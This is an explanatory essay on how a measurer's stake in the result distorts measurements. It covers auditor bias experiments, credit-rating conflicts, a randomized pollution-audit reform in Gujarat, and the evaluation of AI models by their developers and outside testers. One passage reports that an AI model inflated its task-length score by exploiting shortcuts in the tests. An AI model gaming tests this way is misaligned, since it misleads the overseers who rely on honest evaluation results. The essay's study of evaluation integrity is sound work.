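# When the party measuring performance has a stake in the result: safeguards from emissions tests, clinical trials and credit ratings, and their use in AI evaluation

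## How a stake in the result distorts a measurement

Many of the measurements that buyers, patients and investors rely on come from organisations that stand to gain or lose by the result. Carmakers test their own cars' emissions, drug companies run trials of their own drugs, rating agencies collect fees from the borrowers whose debt they rate, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish tests of their own models. One ordinary reason is that a product's maker usually already has the equipment, the expertise and the product itself, all of which an outsider would have to obtain.

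The *measured party* is the company or person whose product or performance is being measured. The *measurer* is whoever runs the test, scores it or reports the result, and may be the measured party itself. A *stake* is anything the measurer gains or loses depending on the result, such as sales, fees, future access or a job. An outside measurer can also have a stake. For example, a surveyor who gets most of his work from one estate agent has a reason to keep that agent's clients happy.

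When the party measuring a product has a stake in the result, a good result may reflect a good product or a distorted measurement, and readers often cannot tell which.

### Four points at which a result can bend

A measurer with a stake in the result can distort it before taking any readings, by choosing what to test and how. For example, a landlord who wants to show that a flat is quiet can take the sound reading at eleven on a Sunday morning. The reading will be accurate, but it won't include the lorries that pass under the window on weekdays.

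The measured party can also distort the result through what it submits for testing. A restaurant that recognises a critic can serve its best steak. Volkswagen did something similar on a large scale when it programmed diesel cars to run cleaner in the laboratory than on the road.

Scoring is the third point at which a stake can distort a measurement. A teacher who marks her own class's exam, knowing that the school will publish the average, has to decide whether a half-right answer earns the mark. If she gives the benefit of the doubt thirty times, the average rises, though no single decision looks wrong.

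The last point is the report. A man on a diet weighs himself every morning and tells his doctor about Tuesday.

A safeguard at one of these points does not protect the others. Strict marking does not make up for an exam that covers only the easy chapters, and a complete report on the steak a restaurant serves a critic does not show what it serves other diners.

### Fraud, selection and judgement that leans

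A stake in the result can distort a measurement even when the measurer makes no false statements. It can also lead to fraud, in which the measurer knows the truth and reports something else, or rigs the test.

A party with a stake in the result can distort a measurement by choosing which of several honest results to report. For example, a baker might have to report the weight of a 500-gram loaf using a scale whose readings scatter around the true weight with a standard deviation of 10 grams (about two readings in three fall within 10 grams of the truth). If the baker weighs the loaf five times and reports the heaviest reading, the reported weight will be about 12 grams too high on average. With twenty weighings, the excess grows to about 19 grams. An inspector who checked the baker's notebook would find the reported reading there, because it was real. To detect the selection, the inspector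 needs all the readings, or a commitment made beforehand about which one will count. Clinical researchers publicly register their trials before the results exist for much the same reason.

A stake can also distort a measurement by shaping what the measurer believes. This is harder to see because it happens in the measurer's head, and he reports exactly what he believes. A penalty for lying does little to deter someone who does not think he is lying. Most of the evidence comes from general psychology, and some of the researchers behind it have applied it to accountants, whose job is to be impartial.

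### Why honest accountants produce biased audits

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they follow accepted accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, but the company hires and pays the auditor and can switch to another. When a large fraud goes unreported, people suspect that the auditor saw it and kept quiet.

In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein thought that auditors very rarely misreport their judgements deliberately. Professional codes, they said, assume that an auditor forms a sound judgement and is tempted only when reporting it. They thought bias enters earlier, while the auditor is interpreting the evidence. People who want a certain conclusion find the arguments for it more convincing without noticing that they do, which psychologists call self-serving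 bias.

Part of their evidence was a role-play of a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants played plaintiff or defendant, read the same file, and predicted what an impartial judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted substantially higher awards than defendants did. Neither paying participants for accuracy nor having them write an essay arguing the other side's case had a measurable effect. When the researchers explained the bias to participants and tested their understanding of it, the participants concluded that it would affect their opponents. The bias shrank substantially when participants learned their role only after reading the file, which suggests that it arises while people are interpreting the evidence.

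This bias can easily affect audits because accounting standards are often ambiguous. Auditors also know the clients a harsh opinion would hurt, and would quickly lose those clients' business. A soft opinion would hurt investors they don't know, who may lose money years later.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) ran a company-valuation experiment with 112 people in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, and all four read the same packet about a firm called E-Settle. The agents first advised their own side on the price, in reports that both buyer and seller saw. Each agent then wrote a valuation for the experimenter alone, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the firm at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation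 came within $3 million of that figure.

Sellers' agents privately valued the firm at $17.6 million on average, while buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million. The researchers then asked the agents how much their role had affected their valuation. Sellers' agents said it had raised theirs by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents said it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates explain only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

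The researchers also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, some received a payment tied to the sale price, and some depended on future business that the client could grant or refuse. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. Agents on the flat fee still favored their clients, even though they had nothing to gain by it. This suggests that changing the fee alone may not remove bias, although with only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

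These agents were volunteers who had answered flyers and newspaper advertisements. To test professionals, Moore and colleagues gave five ambiguous accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Half read that the company in the case had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Nine asked the researchers to leave out their answers. Among the rest, the company's auditors approved its accounting 29% of the time and the investor's auditors 21%. The difference is modest and only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, the client was imaginary, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which gave the auditors reason to guard against bias.

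These findings may not fully apply to working life. Unlike real auditors, the participants did not risk a lawsuit or prosecution. The agents in the E-Settle experiment may have kept their private figures close to their public advice to be consistent, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge. And *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (King, 2002) found that the bias disappeared when participants playing auditors belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to conform to the group's goals. So "impossibility" is too strong a word. The experiments do support the narrower claim that honest people who work for one side tend to favour it and underestimate how much they do so, and that a small reward for accuracy does not correct the bias.

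### AI evaluation and the developer's two-way stake

An AI *model* is a computer program that has learned from data to turn inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer or working code. Products like chatbots combine one or more models with other software. Developers test their models before and after release, and these tests are of two broad kinds.

A *capability benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, used to score what a model can do. A *hazard evaluation* tests whether a model can or would do something dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists what such tests look for: knowledge useful for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; skill at psychological manipulation; the ability to carry out AI research; and autonomy that could put a system beyond control. Some hazard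 evaluations question the model directly. Others, known as uplift studies, compare people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have, for instance, only the internet.

The developer usually publishes the results of its own tests in a *system card* when it releases the model. A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's safety claims. It has no model to sell, but it often needs the developer's cooperation. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment that draws on non-public information.

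A model's score also depends heavily on the harness and on elicitation. The *harness* is the software around the model during a test, including its tools, memory, number of retries and budget. *Elicitation* is the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a simulated cyberattack exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) without changing the model, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget.

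A developer gains from a high score on a capability benchmark, which helps to sell the model, and from a low score on a hazard evaluation. Many developers have published frameworks that tie dangerous capabilities to burdensome obligations, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen of them. OpenAI's framework requires security controls and safeguards for a model that reaches the "High" level, and stops further development of one that reaches "Critical" until the safeguards meet a stricter standard. Meta's framework rules out releasing a model that reaches its "High" level. Drug companies similarly want a trial to find a large benefit and few side effects, and careless monitoring will detect few side effects.

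Weak elicitation therefore makes a developer's model look less capable on a capability benchmark and safer on a test for dangerous capabilities. Suppose that a model fails a set of programming tasks because the harness lost the record of the model's earlier steps. On a capability benchmark, the developer's engineers have a strong reason to find the fault, fix it and run the test again. If the same fault makes the model fail at breaking into a computer network, the failure looks like good news, and even honest engineers can easily accept it without looking for a fault. This is an inference, because the experiments on auditors involved no AI evaluators, but both situations combine ambiguous evidence with a measurer who works for one side. An outsider can't tell from a low score whether the model is unable to do a dangerous task or the testers didn't push it hard enough. OpenAI, which has this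 stake itself, calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure" and wants reports to describe a score as a lower bound if performance was still improving when the testers stopped.

Developers have an incentive to report low hazard scores, but it does not always decide what they report. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that their new models had crossed a danger threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. Developers also have a reason to report high scores on some hazardous skills, such as finding flaws in software, because those skills help sell the model. But Brundage and colleagues describe a "structural conflict of interest" in companies that race to release a model while deciding whether it is safe to release, with pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

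All four points of distortion occur in AI evaluation. The choice of what to test and how includes the harness and the budget. The object tested can also differ, because a developer may test a model with its protective filters on or off, or test a version other than the one it releases. Scoring can change a result substantially. METR, a third-party evaluator, estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle, measured by the time a human would need. Counting every apparent success gave roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of those successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without them the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

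In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that selective reporting can make even a rigorous evaluation misleading. They graded 20 evaluation reports, from developers and outside organisations, on how fully each disclosed its context. The average score for disclosing how the evaluators were chosen and paid was 0.15 out of 2, so a reader of most of those reports could not have worked out what stake the evaluators had.

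Anyone setting up or judging a measurement like this can consider the same questions in the same order. The first is who chooses the measurer and who pays, because whoever controls the choice can influence everything after it. The second is what the measurer fixes before there are results to choose from. The third is whether the object under test is the one that people will actually use. Next are who sees the questions beforehand and who sees the evidence afterwards. The last is what consequences the party that made the report faces if it turns out to be false.

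## Who chooses and pays the measurer: credit ratings and an experiment in India

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually wants a credit rating on them. The rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA at the top to D for debt already in default. Ratings of BBB− and above count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business.

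Under *issuer-pays*, the borrower pays the agency that rates its debt, and investors read the rating for free. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the amount borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, a company borrowing $500 million would have paid $212,500. A better rating can save the company more than that in interest. Some pension funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, and banks and insurers can keep less capital in reserve against higher-rated bonds.

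Rating agencies sold their ratings to investors by subscription until the early 1970s, when they began charging borrowers instead. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) notes that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. A subscriber with a photocopier could pass the ratings on to people who had paid nothing.

### How a borrower shops for a rating

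A borrower who can choose among agencies can ask several of them what rating they would give, then hire the one that offers the highest. Economists call this rating shopping. It inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest, because honest estimates vary and the borrower picks the most favorable one.

Companies can't easily shop for favorable ratings on ordinary corporate bonds. Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable bonds that companies sell publicly in the United States, whether or not the company pays. They can do this because listed companies publish their accounts. A company that dislikes Moody's rating can refuse to pay for it, but can't stop investors from seeing it.

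Pooled debt is different. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a company that buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for it by selling its own notes, in layers called tranches. Losses on the pool fall on the bottom tranche first, so the top tranche can be much safer than the average loan in the pool. The larger the share of the notes that an agency will rate AAA, the more cheaply the bank arranging the deal can finance it. The bank also holds the data about the pool, and an agency can't publish a rating without that data.

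*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how these ratings were made. The banks arranging the deals had free copies of the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the probable result before they asked for a rating. The agency and the bank then discussed the assumptions, sometimes over several rounds. If they couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and take the deal to another agency. The bank was under pressure too, because prospectuses often made the sale conditional on a AAA rating from a named agency, but it could also redesign the deal until it passed.

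### What changed when S&P began to charge borrowers

Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated many of the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the borrowers. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011), Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this difference to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

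Before the switch, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. The higher ratings cut the borrower's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved about $51,000 a year per bond in 1974 dollars.

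Because the researchers compared S&P's ratings with Moody's on the same bonds, a change in the economy or in the quality of borrowers can't easily explain the rise. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, which suggests that the fee caused the rise. However, the researchers had only one switch to study, and a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh on some borrowers while investors were paying it. The comparison shows that payment moved the ratings modestly in the payer's favour, in a market where anyone could check the borrower's accounts.

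### Mortgage securities and upward adjustments

The best-known failure of issuer-pays ratings came with the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, created by the US Congress, called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities rated AAA that year.

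That figure shows how badly the ratings failed but does little to explain why. House prices fell across the whole country, and an agency with no stake in the result might also have failed to expect that. Comparing deals that went through the same crash helps separate a bad forecast from a biased one.

Griffin and Tang used records from one of the three large rating agencies to study 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each deal, they compared the share of notes that qualified as AAA under the agency's own computer model with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. On average, the share was 63.4% under the model and 75.5% in the actual ratings. The agency had adjusted the model's result upwards in 84% of deals.

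An adjustment can be legitimate, because a model may leave out factors an analyst should account for, such as the manager's experience or insurance against losses. But Griffin and Tang found that such factors explained almost none of the adjustments, and that the model's own result explained far more. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA share, it allowed 42.6%, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth where the model allowed the largest share, the agency added essentially nothing. The adjustments raised the AAA share of weak deals to roughly that of strong ones.

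Larger adjustments by the analysts were associated with more downgrades by July 2009, even after the researchers controlled for the type of deal and the year of issue. If the analysts had been adding real knowledge, the deals they adjusted most should have held up at least as well as the others. This is the most telling result, because a nationwide fall in house prices does not explain it. The agency also applied its own definitions leniently. Until April 2007, more than nine in ten of the AAA tranches met only the default standard it had set for AA.

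The researchers could not see why analysts made each adjustment, and some factor missing from their data may explain part of the pattern. They also did not find proof of fraud. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had found no evidence that the agency compromised its standards to please issuers. That statement seemed correct to Griffin and Tang, since an examination of over two million emails had turned up only a few embarrassing ones. Analysts who believed each adjustment was reasonable would have written few such emails.

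*Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a single rating. Shopping alone doesn't explain this, because if banks had simply picked the most generous agency, tranches that passed two tests should have been safer. Agencies also adjusted their results upwards when a competitor was using more lenient assumptions, to avoid losing the deal. The paper calls this catering. A second opinion offers little protection when both measurers are trying to match each other's leniency.

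### Does competition make ratings better?

Before the crisis, many policymakers blamed the dominance of Moody's and S&P for poor ratings and wanted more competition. Fitch became a larger competitor, merging with another agency in 1997 and buying two more in 2000. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

Becker and Milbourn used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to see how the two older agencies, Moody's and S&P, responded between 1995 and 2006. Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies gave higher ratings. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade (from A− to A, for instance) for about one firm in five, or one in nine when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time. The ratings were also less useful for predicting default. Firms that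 S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that a good reputation is worth less to an agency that expects to lose business anyway. An agency with a secure market share needs its reputation to protect years of future fees. When a rival starts taking those fees, pleasing current customers becomes relatively more attractive.

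Bae, Kang and Wang dispute this result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). After controlling for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Ratings would have risen without any inflation if Fitch happened to expand in industries whose credit was improving in ways that accounts don't capture. The evidence from government ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

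Competition seems to have helped in at least one market. Becker and Milbourn cite a study that found ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best. They also cite evidence that competition improves stock analysts' forecasts. But the investors who use those forecasts pay for them, indirectly, and learn fairly soon whether they were right, whereas a corporate bond may not mature for ten or twenty years after its first rating. The evidence leaves open how much harm Fitch's growth did, if any, but it gives a buyer of measurements little reason to expect that adding measurers will keep them honest while the measured party still chooses among them.

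### The case for letting borrowers pay

The agencies' main defence is that they depend on their reputation. Investors would stop trusting an agency whose AAA bonds kept defaulting, and borrowers would then have no reason to pay for its grades. Thomas McGuire, a former executive vice president of Moody's, called the agency's track record "our bread and butter" in 1995. Becker and Milbourn cite some support for this defence in a study of ratings between 1997 and 2002, which found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

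However, reputation works slowly when defaults are rare and come years after the rating. In CDOs, a banker could reward leniency within weeks, and investors discovered this only when the housing market fell. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two further comparisons. In the first, an agency paid by borrowers and an agency paid by investors rated the same companies, and their ratings differed most where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In the second, two teams at a single agency had the same reputation to protect, but the team that monitored existing CDOs, which did not have to win the deal, judged them more accurately than the team that rated new ones.

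A second defence of issuer-pays is that everyone can read the ratings. A small pension fund sees the same grade as a large bank, and outsiders can compare the grades with later defaults. Most of the studies described above depended on such records. An agency funded by subscriptions would have to keep its ratings secret from people who hadn't paid, which is harder now than in 1970 because photocopying is easier. Public access is a real advantage of issuer-pays, but other sources of money could also fund free ratings.

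Defenders also say that investors have a stake in ratings. An investor who owns a bond doesn't want a downgrade, because it lowers the bond's price, while one who is about to buy may prefer a low rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which a paying client's position biased participants' ratings, although less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. So charging investors instead of borrowers would replace one conflict with another, although investors, unlike borrowers, don't all want high ratings.

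Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that rating shopping happens, but argues that removing the incentive to inflate ratings would not be enough to make them accurate. An agency that no longer gains by rating borrowers too highly might just do less work. This is a good objection to any scheme that only removes a bad incentive, and it suggests that whoever sets up the measurement must also give the measurer a reason to get the answer right.

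### What the reforms after 2008 changed

The reform that went furthest, a plan by Senator Al Franken, won a US Senate vote in May 2010 but never took effect. Under the plan, a board overseen by the SEC would have assigned an agency to give each new structured product (such as a CDO) its first rating. Borrowers would still have paid but would no longer have chosen the first agency. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea instead. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following year, but did not create the board.

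Another reform limited the arranging bank's control over data. Since 2010 an SEC rule has required the arranger of a structured product to put the information it gives its hired agency on a password-protected website, where other registered agencies can use it. The rule was meant to encourage agencies that weren't hired to publish their own ratings and expose inflated ones. But unsolicited ratings of these products have stayed rare. An agency that publishes one does the analysis without a fee and would annoy a bank that might hire it next time.

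Some smaller changes did alter the agencies' incentives. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required upfront payment for reviewing a mortgage deal, so that an agency's pay would depend less on being chosen to rate it. Dodd-Frank limited the other services that agencies can sell to the companies they rate, though Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* still described such income as a source of conflict years later. The Act also required federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, which reduces the reward for an inflated rating. Despite these measures and some large legal settlements, the borrower still chooses and pays the agency.

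### Private ratings in insurers' portfolios

The same dispute has returned in life insurance. US state regulators still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold against a bond. Many insurers now buy debt that carries a private letter rating, which the agency shows to the borrower and the investors but does not publish.

Private ratings weaken two of the arguments for having issuers pay for ratings. The public can't read them, so outsiders struggle to check an agency's record. And the investor may want a high rating as much as the borrower does, since a better grade lets an insurer hold less capital and report higher profits. An inflated rating is most likely to hurt policyholders, who probably don't know the rating exists.

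Such holdings have grown from $46 billion to $481 billion, or from 1.5% to 12% of life insurers' bond portfolios, according to a study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, which Institutional Investor summarised. They concluded that private ratings systematically understate credit risk and that insurers may need up to $4.5 billion more capital each year as a result. Columbia Business School's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) adds that the private ratings were less accurate than public ones. The privately rated share varies widely between insurers. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* puts it at 24% for Athene, owned by the investment firm Apollo, and 36% for Everlake, owned by Blackstone.

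The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the insurance regulators' analysts compared private ratings with their own assessments for 109 securities that had moved to private ratings by 2023. Nearly all of them had a better grade from the rating agency than from the regulators' staff, by 2.74 steps on average. That is a large difference, but it may not hold for private ratings in general, because owners may have sought them mainly for securities where they expected a disagreement.

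KBRA, an agency that issues private ratings, published a rebuttal to the Columbia study in June 2026. *Private Credit* (2026) questions the study's methods and its reading of the evidence, but accepts that private ratings should face scrutiny. KBRA has an obvious stake in the dispute. The regulators' staff are not entirely neutral either, because a finding of inflated ratings supports giving them more power.

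The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the state regulators coordinate, voted in August 2024 to let its valuation office challenge a rating that doesn't reasonably reflect risk. KBRA noted that the planned start in January 2026 slipped, but NAIC minutes from the summer of 2026 describe the power as operational. In May 2026 the association also proposed to examine the agencies themselves, admitting to "blind reliance" on tables in which each agency states how its own grades correspond to the regulators' categories (NAIC, 2026). The insurer and the borrower still choose who rates the debt, but an office they did not hire can now overrule the rating. It is too early to know how often the office will do so or whether agencies will become stricter in anticipation.

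### Pollution audits in Gujarat

While Congress was deciding not to assign credit raters, the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat was testing a system that assigned environmental auditors to factories. Duflo and colleagues designed the experiment with the regulator and ran it during 2009 and 2010. Its evidence is unusually good because the factories that got the new arrangement were chosen at random.

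Since 1996 a court order had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the waste water and the chimney gases. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed specified degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit. A factory that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

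The price of an audit suggested that these rules weren't working. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), and some reports were on sale for less than half that. Taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore could not have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the audits useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

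The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system. For the other 233, they changed the following:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and leave a small profit.
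- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. An unannounced repeat measurement of this kind is a *back-check*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings agreed with the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of the plants under the old system. The auditors there did not know that anyone might check their work, and the results had no effect on their pay. The researchers could then compare the auditors' figures with independent readings in both groups.

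### What the back-checks found

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. They placed 73% of all plants just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range, and 59% over the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one that passes and looks ordinary.

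Across all pollutants, the back-checks found about 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors reported about 85%. So around 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not eliminate false reporting. For suspended particles, the assigned auditors still reported 39% of readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

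Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new scheme than at plants in the old one. This counts against the explanation that more honest firms had volunteered for the new scheme, because the same firms, with the same staff and equipment, reported differently depending on who had chosen and paid them and whether anyone would check. It also counts against the idea that the extra income made auditors more honest, since a firm had that income whichever plant it was auditing. When the within-firm comparison uses only the smaller set of readings that the colleges had repeated, the estimated improvement is similar in direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

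The factories also polluted less under the new scheme. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants than at those under the old system, with nearly all of the difference in water pollution. Several extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14. They argued for keeping the original readings because those plants had long records of violations.

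The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. More honest audits did lead the worst polluters to clean up, because they had reason to fear the regulator's penalties. The regulator ordered closures or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

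### Which part of the reform did the work?

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new scheme got all the changes together. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not have usefully estimated the effect of each change separately.

The researchers expected the parts of the reform to depend on one another. If a plant still chooses its auditor, an auditor with a reputation for leniency will keep finding work even if back-checks sometimes embarrass him. If nobody checks, an assigned auditor can keep the higher fee and make up the readings, or accept a bribe. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling has a reason to skip it.

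The experiment gives some hints about the effects of individual parts of the new scheme. Reported pollution at plants in the scheme jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, exactly when pay for accuracy began, but did not jump at plants under the old system. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful than random assignment, flat pay and back-checks alone had, which supports Lucas's point about the need for a positive reason to be accurate. But the start date was not chosen at random, and something else might have changed that January. Auditors at plants under the old system also reported more accurately after a recent back-check there, so the prospect of being caught probably mattered too.

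The result is consistent with the experiment by Moore and colleagues in which agents on a flat fee still favoured their clients, because a flat fee was only one of the changes made in Gujarat. Moore's agents also sincerely believed their valuations, whereas many Gujarat auditors seem to have invented their readings. Back-checks could in principle correct either kind of error, since they compare one number with another regardless of what the auditor believed.

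Accuracy is harder to check for credit ratings than for chimney emissions. A college could measure the same chimney with the same equipment ten days later, but nobody can measure a bond's chance of default that way. A second agency can offer another opinion, but it may take ten years to find out whether a rating was accurate, if anyone ever does. Rating agencies could be assigned at random and paid a flat fee, but paying them for accuracy would be much harder. For complicated work, where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year, which also give the two more time to become friendly.

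The researchers estimated that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water, but they called these figures far from definitive. The results convinced Gujarat's regulator, which changed its rules on 23 January 2015 so that auditors would be randomly assigned and have their work double-checked, according to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study. In describing the new rules, 3ie mentions neither the central pool nor the bonus for accuracy, so the regulator may have adopted only half of the package tested. The rule change also doesn't show how auditors have behaved since. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might weaken after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

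## Who chooses and pays the evaluators of AI models

AI developers mostly choose who tests their models, much as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors before the reform. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders usually evaluate a leading model because its developer has volunteered it or hired them. The developer controls the terms in both cases. Several US states passed laws on outside audits in 2026, and members of Congress introduced a federal bill, but nearly all of these measures would still let the developer pick the auditor.

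### Who tests the models

Developers run most of the tests in their system cards. Outside organisations also test models, often before release. METR and Apollo Research look for dangerous autonomy and deceptive behaviour, and Transluce has tested how models behave in conversations about mental health. SecureBio tests whether a model has knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, and whether its safeguards work. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. AVERI, the institute behind the auditing proposals of Brundage and colleagues, works on how audits should be done but doesn't test models itself.

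In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators in their companies and give them privileges similar to an employee's. Anthropic also set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Kalkar and colleagues, there is already tension over what the embedded evaluators may publish.

The government institutes have public budgets. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to models and computing credits. Philanthropists fund much of the non-profit work, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes that funding as unpredictable and too small to meet demand.

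### Stakes that remain without a fee

An evaluator that refuses fees can still lose early access to a developer's next model by publishing a harsh report, because the developer decides who gets access.

Free computing credits create a similar dependence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. They also draw on Meredith Whittaker's earlier argument that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might cost them access, even if nobody threatens them.

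Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on someone else's infrastructure were at most partially independent. This follows partly from the definitions, because an evaluator counts as fully independent only if it can carry on without risking its access. The study doesn't measure how often anyone softened a finding.

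Donors and staff can have stakes too. A donor who owns shares in an AI company may lose money if an evaluator reports that the company's model is dangerous. Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of specialists. A tester who hopes to work for the developer next year has a stake that won't appear in either organisation's accounts. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers, with shared networks and similar ideas about which risks matter.

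### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for calling an outside evaluation independent. It covers the evaluators' access and resources, their freedom to choose methods and present results, and their openness about how they worked. SecureBio says that its own principles expand on it. The main rules on conflicts of interest are these:

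- **Control (section 2.2).** The developer of the system under test must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances.
- **Disclosure (section 2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts that are relevant to the evaluation.
- **Competitors' shares (section 2.4(3)).** If a competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose it.
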